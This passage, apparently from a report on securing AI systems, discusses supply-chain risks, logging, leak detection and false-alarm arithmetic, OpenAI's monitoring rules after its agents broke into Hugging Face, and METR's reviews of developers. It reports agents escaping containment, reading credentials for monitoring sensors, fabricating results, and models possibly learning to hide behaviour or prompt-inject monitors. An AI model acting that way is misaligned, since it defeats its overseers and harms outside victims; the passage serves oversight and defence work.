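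If the law firm ran a model on its own computers, it would not need the routing service, the host or the cloud provider. The cheapest complete machine in Dragos's examples costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks only the most sensitive work justifies the expense for most teams. The firm would also become responsible for the software, including any flaw like the one in SGLang.

### Packages that arrive with a flaw or a back door

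Software suppliers' code runs on the systems that handle prompts, even if the suppliers never receive the prompts themselves. Nanos and colleagues list a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM among the incidents of autumn 2026. Developers use LiteLLM to call many companies' models through one interface, so the program often has access to keys for all of them. If an attacker alters such a package, every company that installs the altered version runs the attacker's code.

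Pinning makes a build system accept only one exact version of a package, identified by its digest. If an attacker later publishes a malicious update, the system ignores it. Pinning doesn't help if the version was already malicious when the developer chose it. The system can also require a signature, but an attacker who steals the signing key can get around this check, as they can with a developer's own code.

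An operator can also wait before installing new package versions. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a tool that stores copies of packages from more than 20 public collections and holds back each new version for a set period. The delay helps only if someone else discovers a problem with the version in the meantime. The newsletter also mentions a free tool that plants canary credentials in build systems. These may catch a malicious package that steals keys as soon as it runs.

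Delaying an update is harmful when the new version fixes a dangerous flaw. A company that held back every SGLang update for two weeks would stay exposed for that long after a fix came out. The tool allows exceptions for individual packages, but someone has to notice the warning and grant one quickly. nextgenoperator's *the ai stack is code now secure it like code* adds that a private collection of packages needs its own updates, access controls and staff on call, and that a neglected one becomes a risk itself.

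### Supply-chain rules in the SL5 draft

The strictest approach removes most of these companies from the chain. Thiergart and colleagues require an air gap, so no outside routing service, inference host or analytics vendor can receive prompts over a network. The remaining suppliers mostly deliver inputs such as chips, software and training data, so the main danger becomes sabotage.

Under the draft, the developer ranks its suppliers by how critical they are and continuously assesses them against a security baseline. It may buy only from approved bidders and manufacturers, and its requirements also apply to their subcontractors. Staff inspect components for counterfeits and tampering, and the suppliers' developers undergo screening. The draft also calls for more than one source of supply "where feasible". That qualification matters for AI accelerators, because only a few companies make suitable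 ones and a developer can't switch quickly.

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as another component, since an attacker could plant text that corrupts a model during training or manipulates it later. The developer keeps incoming data in an isolated area until it has passed automated checks and human review. But people can't read all of it. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 25,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers could read only samples and whatever the automated checks flagged. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such checks can reliably detect a sophisticated attack.

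## Recording activity and detecting a leak in time

Some employees, suppliers and agents will get past the controls on them. An operator finds out only if it records what happens at each connection, and it can stop a leak only if someone notices the signs in time.

### What operators record

A log is a list of events in the order they happened. A useful entry gives the time, the account or program responsible, what it tried to do and whether it succeeded. Failed attempts belong in the log too, because an intruder often fails several times before getting in.

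| Connection | Typical entries | Leak they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts | Logins, devices, requests for access and their approvers | A stolen session token in use on an unfamiliar device |
| Network boundary | Destination, size and time of each transfer | Weights or a database on their way out |
| Programming interface | Account, number of requests, prompts and responses | Distillation spread over many accounts |
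| Agents' tools | Each tool call, with the data sent and returned | A private file emailed to a stranger |
| Servers | Programs started, restarts, attestation reports | Unapproved software on an inference server |
| Configuration | Changes to allow-lists, permissions and logging | A new path out of the network |

Gaps in the record are easy to overlook. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes agents that ran without logging. Anthropic noticed them only through the damage they did and had no record to check. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that it had not noticed at the time.

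A lack of alerts can mean either that nothing suspicious has happened or that the monitor has stopped working. Operators can check whether the monitor still works by regularly staging a harmless event that should set off an alarm. OpenAI is adding automated probes of this kind to its research systems, along with more sensors on individual machines.

### From an entry to a shutdown

Suppose a thief steals the session token of a support employee at a chatbot company and starts copying customers' conversations. The login system records the employee's session coming from a new internet address. The database records a request for 400,000 conversations. The network boundary records an upload to a storage site that nobody at the company has used before.

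Each entry could have an innocent explanation, such as the employee travelling or preparing a report. Monitoring software therefore matches entries by account and time, and raises an alert when all three appear within a few minutes. An analyst on call phones the employee, who was asleep. The analyst cancels the session, blocks the storage site and suspends the account's access to the database. Investigators later use the logs to work out which customers to notify.

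This can go wrong at any step. The software may fail to match the entries because two systems use different names for the same account. The analyst may accept a bad explanation or lack the authority to stop anything. It helps if the analyst can shut down something small, such as a single session. An analyst can cancel a session on suspicion because the employee can log in again, but will hesitate to switch off a service with millions of users.

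The analyst in this example steps in after the copying has begun, but other controls act before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the monitoring of the company's internal AI use in the same way, into asynchronous monitoring, which examines what a model has already done, and blocking interventions, such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can stop an agent.

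Blocking an action prevents the harm, but the check has to be quick, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work. A later review can take several minutes and consider a sequence of actions, which may look suspicious only in combination. But it can't recover data that has already leaked, so it suits only actions that the operator can reverse.

Sometimes a delay gives the benefits of both. A mail system could hold any message that sends an attachment to a new recipient for ten minutes while a slower check runs. Few people would notice that delay in email, but chatbot users would not accept it.

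### Why most alarms are false

Leaks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day, one of which is a real leak. Its monitor flags 90 percent of leaks and 0.1 percent of innocent sessions. On an average day:

false alarms = 9,999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

real leaks flagged = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Only about one alert in 11,000 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, a day's alerts take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts. Analysts would almost never find anything and would probably stop looking carefully.

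If a second check with the same error rates examines only the flagged sessions, it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 10,000 innocent ones, which leaves 10. One person can review those in under two hours.

| Checks in a row | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the leak | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 90% | 0.009% |
| Two | 10 | 81% | 7.5% |
| Three | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

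Requiring every check to flag a leak raises the chance of missing it. With three checks, the analysts would have almost nothing to do, but more than a quarter of leaks would go undetected.

The calculation works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. A second copy of the same monitor would flag the same 10,000 innocent sessions. If a different second check wrongly flags even 5 percent of those sessions for the same reason as the first, about 500 false alarms remain instead of 10. Two language models that read the same conversation might both wrongly flag a security researcher's questions about malicious software. A check that looks at where data went, rather than at the text, is less likely to make the same mistake.

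The second check runs on only one session in a thousand, so it could also use a thousand times as much computing power per session as the first without using more in total.

In practice, operators don't know their error rates this precisely. They can measure detection only on leaks they have found or staged, and an attacker who studies the monitor will try to look like an ordinary user.

### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

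OpenAI adopted a staged design of this kind in August 2026, the month after its models broke into Hugging Face. As OpenAI describes it, simple classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the model's tool calls, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The stages look at partly different evidence, which should make their errors more independent. But the investigators only examine cases the classifiers refer to them, so they won't detect a leak that the classifiers miss.

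The rules require this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the requirement to all of that model's inference with tools.

Under its plan of action, OpenAI also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

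Under the last rule, staff who are unsure about an activity now need a reason to let it continue. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that on 27 June, before the break-in, on-call staff had investigated an alert and decided that the evaluation responsible didn't need to stop.

Pausing by default is practical only when false alarms are few. If staff miss the time limit on one alert in ten, ten false alarms a day cause one needless pause, while 10,000 cause a thousand. OpenAI's plan does not give a false-alarm rate. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what had happened, and one incident can't show how often the system would catch a different kind of leak.

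OpenAI is also planting tripwires, which are decoys that work like canaries. They cause few false alarms because legitimate programs don't need to touch them. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of touching a decoy, while only one innocent session in 100 million does so by accident. In the example of 10 million sessions, half the alerts from decoys would be real. But nine in ten intruders would never touch a decoy, so decoys can only supplement the other checks.

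In August, OpenAI was still building two parts of the plan: a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once. Until those work, meeting the time limits depends on someone answering the page and finding the right evaluations to stop.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, although this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the overall burden is unknown. If OpenAI monitored half its compute, monitoring would need extra compute equal to about 10 percent of the total.

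### Stopping the leak before it is complete

A response is useful only if it is faster than the leak. Response time includes the time to notice the activity, decide what to do and shut down. Under OpenAI's rules, notification and the decision to pause can together take an hour, starting when monitoring detects the activity. Any delay in detection adds to that hour.

Shutting down a run can take longer than detecting a problem and starting a review. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began.

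The table shows how much data a thief could take in each of these times over the 10 megabit per second connection used in the earlier comparison of leaks.

| What leaks | Gone after 1 hour | Gone after 2 hours 48 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| A million conversations (10 gigabytes) | 45% | All |
| A cryptographic key (32 bytes) | All | All |

Either response would be fast enough to stop a theft of the weights, but only because the connection is slow. At 10 gigabits per second, a plausible speed for a data centre, a thief could copy out all of Kimi K3's weights in 21 minutes, which is less than OpenAI's 30-minute limit for notification. A developer that relies on people to stop the theft of its weights therefore needs an egress limit to give them time to act. If the limit makes the theft take months, checking traffic once a day may be enough.

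User databases are harder to protect this way because even a partial copy is valuable. A thief can't run a model with 1 percent of its weights, but 1 percent of a million conversations is 10,000 complete ones. The operator can limit how many conversations each account may read. At 1,000 an hour, copying a million would take almost six weeks, and a response within the hour would keep the loss to about 1,000. That is still a serious breach for those customers, so it makes sense to block unusual bulk requests automatically instead of waiting for an analyst.

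An operator cannot interrupt the theft of a key, so it depends on access controls and short expiry times. Monitoring still helps after the theft, because the thief has to use the key to gain anything from it, and logs record that use.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders rarely see how well a company's monitoring works. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got a partial view in October 2026 when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, partly because its safeguards would probably limit the damage.

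Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

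Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during that process. The review's criticism of the monitoring is still credible because it rests on Anthropic's own account, and the company had no obvious reason to make its monitoring look worse than it was.

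According to the security blog's commentary, the cyber incidents in Anthropic's report happened in an area where the company sampled only 0.2 percent of activity. If the sample was random, any one harmful session had a one in 500 chance of review. It would have taken about 350 such sessions to give Anthropic an even chance of reviewing at least one.

Anthropic announced changes before METR's review came out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These changes increase how much activity the monitoring covers, but they don't show how often it recognises a problem in that activity.

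Anthropic also added a classifier to its riskier training environments, which it had paused for several weeks, and modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. A model that gets a higher reward when a monitor flags nothing may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. The monitor would then flag fewer problems even as the model's behaviour got worse.

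### Protecting the logs from tampering

Rein writes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in logs. He argues that developers should prepare for AI systems to get better at concealment by treating whatever an agent writes as untrusted input. Otherwise, a prompt injection in an agent's transcript could manipulate an AI monitor that reads it. He says they should also treat the tools that record and display this output as critical to security. In July, according to Sabin, OpenAI's agents read credentials for sensors in the company's own security monitoring tool.

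A machine should send its log entries to a separate system straight away, and it should be able to add entries there but not change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the machine can then stop sending entries or send false ones, but can't erase those already sent.

The logging system can also make tampering visible by adding to each entry a digest of the previous one. If someone changes entry 500, it no longer matches the digest in entry 501. An intruder who controls the logging system could recalculate every later digest, but if a different machine stores a copy of the latest digest every minute, the intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of entries unnoticed. These checks show whether anyone has changed an entry, but not whether it was true when written.

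### Logs that leak

A log that contains prompts and responses is worth stealing, as Together AI found when an outsider downloaded its stored samples. Encrypting the log reduces the danger. The server that writes it can hold a public key that only encrypts, while the matching private key is kept elsewhere and can be used only by two people together. An intruder on the server can then read new conversations as they arrive, but not the months of old ones in the log. Monitoring software also needs to read the text, so it must either examine each conversation before encryption or have its own tightly restricted access to the private key.

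Most analysts can start with the account, the time and the amount of data, and request the text of a conversation only when an alert justifies it. The operator should log those requests as well, because an analyst with free access to every conversation is an insider risk.

The longer an operator keeps its logs, the more a thief can take from them. If a service logs 10 million responses a day, totaling 30 gigabytes, and deletes them after 30 days, a thief can find at most 900 gigabytes, compared with 11 terabytes if the service keeps them for a year. But deleting logs also removes information that investigators could use. Linwei Ding copied files from Google for eleven months, and logs that went back only 30 days would have shown only the end of the copying.

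An operator can keep records of who sent how much data, when and where for longer than it keeps the full text. At 200 bytes an entry, a year of these records would take up about 730 gigabytes, less than a month of full text. Investigators could then still trace an old transfer, although they might not be able to tell what was in it.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's retention policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) noted that the order covered temporary chats and responses to API customers, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days.

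Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). A few days later she refused to reconsider the preservation order. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that she thought it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate.

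OpenAI objected that the order overreached and put users' privacy at risk. On 26 June Judge Sidney Stein rejected its challenge. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That may be true of some users, but the order also kept the chats of everyone who had deleted a medical question or a password.

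On 9 October Wang approved an agreement between the two sides to end the order. The agreement lifted OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September, 136 days after the order began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it continued to preserve outputs from certain accounts.

OpenAI (2025) said later that month that it was storing this data, which dated from April to September 2025, where only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. It had not given the data to the newspaper or the court. Chats that users had deleted still remained in storage, where a future breach or court order could expose them. OpenAI could not have preserved text it had never stored, so an operator that wants its promise of deletion to withstand a court order has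 to store less in the first place.

### Studying use without reading conversations

Operators can learn much about how people use a model without staff reading individual conversations. In one method, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details, and groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, such as 1,000 conversations from many different accounts. This could reveal a coordinated distillation campaign like DeepSeek's, but it would miss an employee who pastes a secret document into a chatbot once, because a single conversation is too small a group for analysts to see.

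Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a model to remove the right details. The operator publishes statistics with random noise added, and chooses the amount of noise so that including or removing any one conversation barely changes the results:

probability of a result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.11, so no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with the conversation as without it.

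The privacy guarantee that protects an innocent user also hides a single leak. An alarm based on these statistics would be at most 1.11 times as likely to sound on a day when one conversation contained a leak as on a day when none did. No improvement in the statistics can raise this limit without weakening the guarantee. The monitor in the earlier example is 900 times as likely to flag a leak as an innocent session, because it examines each session separately.

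To catch individual leaks, software therefore has to examine individual sessions, at least briefly. Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes each request after answering it, so investigators have no text to review later. An operator that keeps the text can limit how much of it people read, most effectively by reducing false alarms. In the example, analysts would open about 3.65 million innocent sessions a year with one check, but only about 3,650 with two independent checks.

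## When containment conflicts with transparency

The controls that protect a model from theft also keep out people with good reason to examine it, including outside testers, governments, the public and most of the developer's own staff. These groups need different kinds of information and access, almost all of which would also be useful to a rival or an attacker.

### What outside testers need to see

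A tester with an ordinary customer's access can measure what a public model does, but can't examine unreleased models or find out whether the company's monitoring works. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower review could establish the basic facts sooner.

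A spy would want much the same list. Transcripts and training data reveal research methods, and the testers' findings can be just as sensitive. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A list of those flaws would have helped an intruder until the companies fixed them.

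Each outside tester is also one more place secrets can leak from. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. METR has worked with at least four of the largest developers, so a serious breach there could expose several companies' secrets at once.

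Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk, because the evidence can stay on the developer's machines and only the conclusions have to leave. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

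### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR used its access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The data included the computing power used in training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

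METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms described in the report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

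Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since a detailed account of what makes research faster is a valuable research method. But the redactions limit what readers can judge more than they would have in a report of simple measurements, which an outsider could trust METR to copy correctly. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. Outsiders can't form a second opinion about such evidence without seeing it.

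Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which anyone trying to predict what happens next would want to read first. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all.

Access exposed one gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested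 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival could probably have learned little from the words "roughly two", so omitting them is much harder to justify than redacting the research data.

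### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised its usage limits so the investigators could analyse them quickly. The investigators took no payment. They could publish the scope and terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

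Where OpenAI removed material, it and the investigators looked for wording both could accept to describe the gap. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the gaps it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. This scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and didn't check its claims. They therefore established independently what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had understood why its boundary failed or whether the new one would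 hold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI and did not publish a separate assessment alongside the other two reports.

Critics said nobody should call such a review independent. OpenAI could delete what it disliked and decide whether to invite the same people back. It might never need to use either power, because investigators who hope to return already have a reason to be gentle.

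Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar case against METR's role at Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

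The best argument for voluntary access is that it produced facts quickly. Wijk and colleagues began while OpenAI was still investigating, and published 36 days after the company admitted responsibility. California sued over the same incident 118 days after the admission, and a court may take years to reach findings. A company also has more reason to be candid with researchers it has invited than with lawyers trying to prove it broke the law. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

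The redaction statement partly answers the critics' objection, because if OpenAI had deleted something important, readers would at least have learned that something was missing. But the statement doesn't cover questions that OpenAI placed out of scope, and it depends on the developer showing investigators the right material. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Investigators can get good information through voluntary access when a company wants to cooperate, but the most important cases may be those in which it doesn't.

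### What governments need to see

To decide whether a developer is endangering people or breaking the law, a government needs incident records, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and evidence that the company has the security it describes. Unlike an invited tester, a government can require the developer to provide them. In August 2026, the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, as Sabin reported.

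If a regulator collected security plans from every large developer, a foreign intelligence service could obtain them all by breaching one office. Regulators can reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and keeping only their conclusions, much as METR does.

California went further than a subpoena on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and calls its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports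 the company had published.

Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that Bonta alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. IBTimes UK (2026) counts the Hugging Face break-in among these escapes in its headline, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Outsiders can't yet judge that number. In a May 2026 report, METR documented a total of 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but these included cases such as fabricated results, which involve no escape. Without a shared definition, a higher count could mean worse containment, better record-keeping or a broader view of what qualifies as an incident. A lawsuit can settle this where an invited review could not, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The judge can also seal documents that contain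 trade secrets, so the court may learn the answer without the public seeing all the evidence.

### What the public learns

The public needs to know what risks a company is taking, whether it keeps its promises, and what happened when something went wrong, but it doesn't need a model's code or weights. Anything a company publishes also reaches its rivals and attackers, so the public gets the most heavily edited version of this information.

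Forlini compared the two companies' reports on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's 37-page report was nearly all text and left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Hugging Face's report, published less than three weeks after the attack, was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. A company that has fixed a flaw can evidently publish a good deal about it, although the decision was easier for Hugging Face because it was the victim.

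The public also found out partly by luck. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, an online essay, calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents attacked another company, since outsiders would otherwise not have heard about OpenAI's internal failures. That is speculative, because OpenAI might have disclosed them anyway. But when a failure stays inside a company, there is no outside victim to report it, so only its staff can.

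### What staff can see in a closed project

Staff can object to a bad decision only if they know about it, so restricting it to a compartment reduces the number of possible critics by as much as the number of possible leakers.

Suppose each person in a project has a 2 percent chance of objecting to a particular bad decision and a 0.1 percent chance each year of leaking the project's secrets. The last row adds five reviewers whose job is to look for mistakes, each with a 30 percent chance of objecting.

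| People in the project | Chance that someone objects | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 18% |
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 20 and five reviewers | 89% | 2.5% |

With these invented figures, a few people with a duty to criticise recover most of what the company lost by closing the project, while adding little risk of leaks. This result depends on the reviewers being free to object. If they all report to the executive whose decision they are reviewing, the 30 percent figure is much too optimistic.

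Confidentiality agreements can also silence critics. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

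A closed project also concentrates power, because a few people decide how to use the most capable models and nobody else knows enough to stop them. Defenders of strict containment can reasonably reply that a thief who takes the weights gains the same power, and may be a government or criminal group that no court or board can restrain. That is a reason to secure the weights, but it doesn't require the company to hide how it uses them. The company can keep a model in an isolated enclave and still tell its board, a regulator and most of its staff which projects the model is working on.

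### Does secrecy about defences help?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Spies and defectors will eventually reveal a design, and an army can change a key much faster than it can replace its equipment. Modern engineers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to whole systems. A secret design also gets less scrutiny. Outside researchers, for example, reported that three large developers had failed to tie encrypted reasoning to a single user, and Apple publishes its Private Cloud Compute software so that others will look for such mistakes.

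The reply is that a company's network has no single key, and its safety also depends on thousands of details, such as which internal service has internet access and which team is behind on its updates. Suppose an intruder knows that one of 200 internal services has a usable flaw but not which one, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm. If the intruder tries the services in random order, the chance of finding the flaw unnoticed is about 43 percent. With a map of the network, the intruder can go straight to the right service, which raises that chance to 99 percent.

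Both arguments can be right, because they concern different information. A developer can publish the design of its controls, such as a two-person rule or a hardware limit on outgoing data, and keep the network map and the list of unfixed flaws secret. If publishing the design alone would let someone in, the design was already too weak. Even keeping the map secret only delays an attacker, and a 43 percent chance of losing a model is uncomfortably high.

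### Does checking a safety claim spread the technology?

Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity. Auditing works when people agree on what to measure, but Cotra writes that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, so an evaluator's approval rests on private judgement. If the evidence were public, other researchers could dispute it, and those disputes could lead to standards.

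However, publishing the evidence may itself spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic's redactions illustrate the problem. If AI is doubling the speed of research, a full explanation of how would help every competitor do the same, including those with weaker safeguards, so publishing it to measure the risk would also increase the risk.

The objection is convincing for research methods but much less so for most safety evidence. A rival would learn very little about building a model from how often a company's monitor misses a staged leak, how long staff take to stop a run, or how many escapes they recorded last year. An attacker might learn something from a weak result, but the company can fix the weakness before publishing. A company could also commit to releasing figures on training methods after a year or two, because those figures lose much of their commercial value once competitors have moved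 past them.

### Comparing the compromises

Several arrangements let someone check a sealed system without opening it to everyone.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site access | A few invited experts | The developer chooses the questions and can end the visit |
| Redaction with stated reasons | Everyone, apart from the removed parts | Readers can't judge whether a removal was justified |
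| Confidential reports to a regulator | Officials | The public has to trust officials to act on them |
| Protected whistleblowing | Whoever the law lets an employee tell | An employee must notice the problem and take a personal risk |
| Attested claims | Anyone with the means to check | They prove only narrow technical facts |
| Published standards | Everyone | A standard describes what a company should do, not what it does |

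A reviewer who sees the unredacted text can make up for much of the weakness in redaction. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, it read the drafts with and without redactions, and part of its review covered what the public version left out. METR (2026) did the same for the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The practice isn't consistent. Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR did not consider whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

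Heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that, except where noted, none of them removed anything important to its conclusions. It may have been redacted less because METR was studying whether agents could escape a company's control, not how the company speeds up its research.

Attestation, in which hardware proves what software it is running, could replace trust on a few points. A developer could use it to show that an approved monitor was running on every inference server without revealing any conversations. But attestation couldn't show whether the monitor is effective. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from reading and judging withheld examples, which attestation can't replace.

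On-site access and published standards best make up for each other's weaknesses. The worst feature of the OpenAI visit was that the company set the questions. If evaluators instead worked through a public standard, such as RAND's benchmarks or the SL5 draft, the developer could keep the evidence on its machines while the public saw which items it had passed, failed or declined to answer. Whistleblowing is the last resort for exposing whatever the company hides from its visitors.

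### What the law now requires

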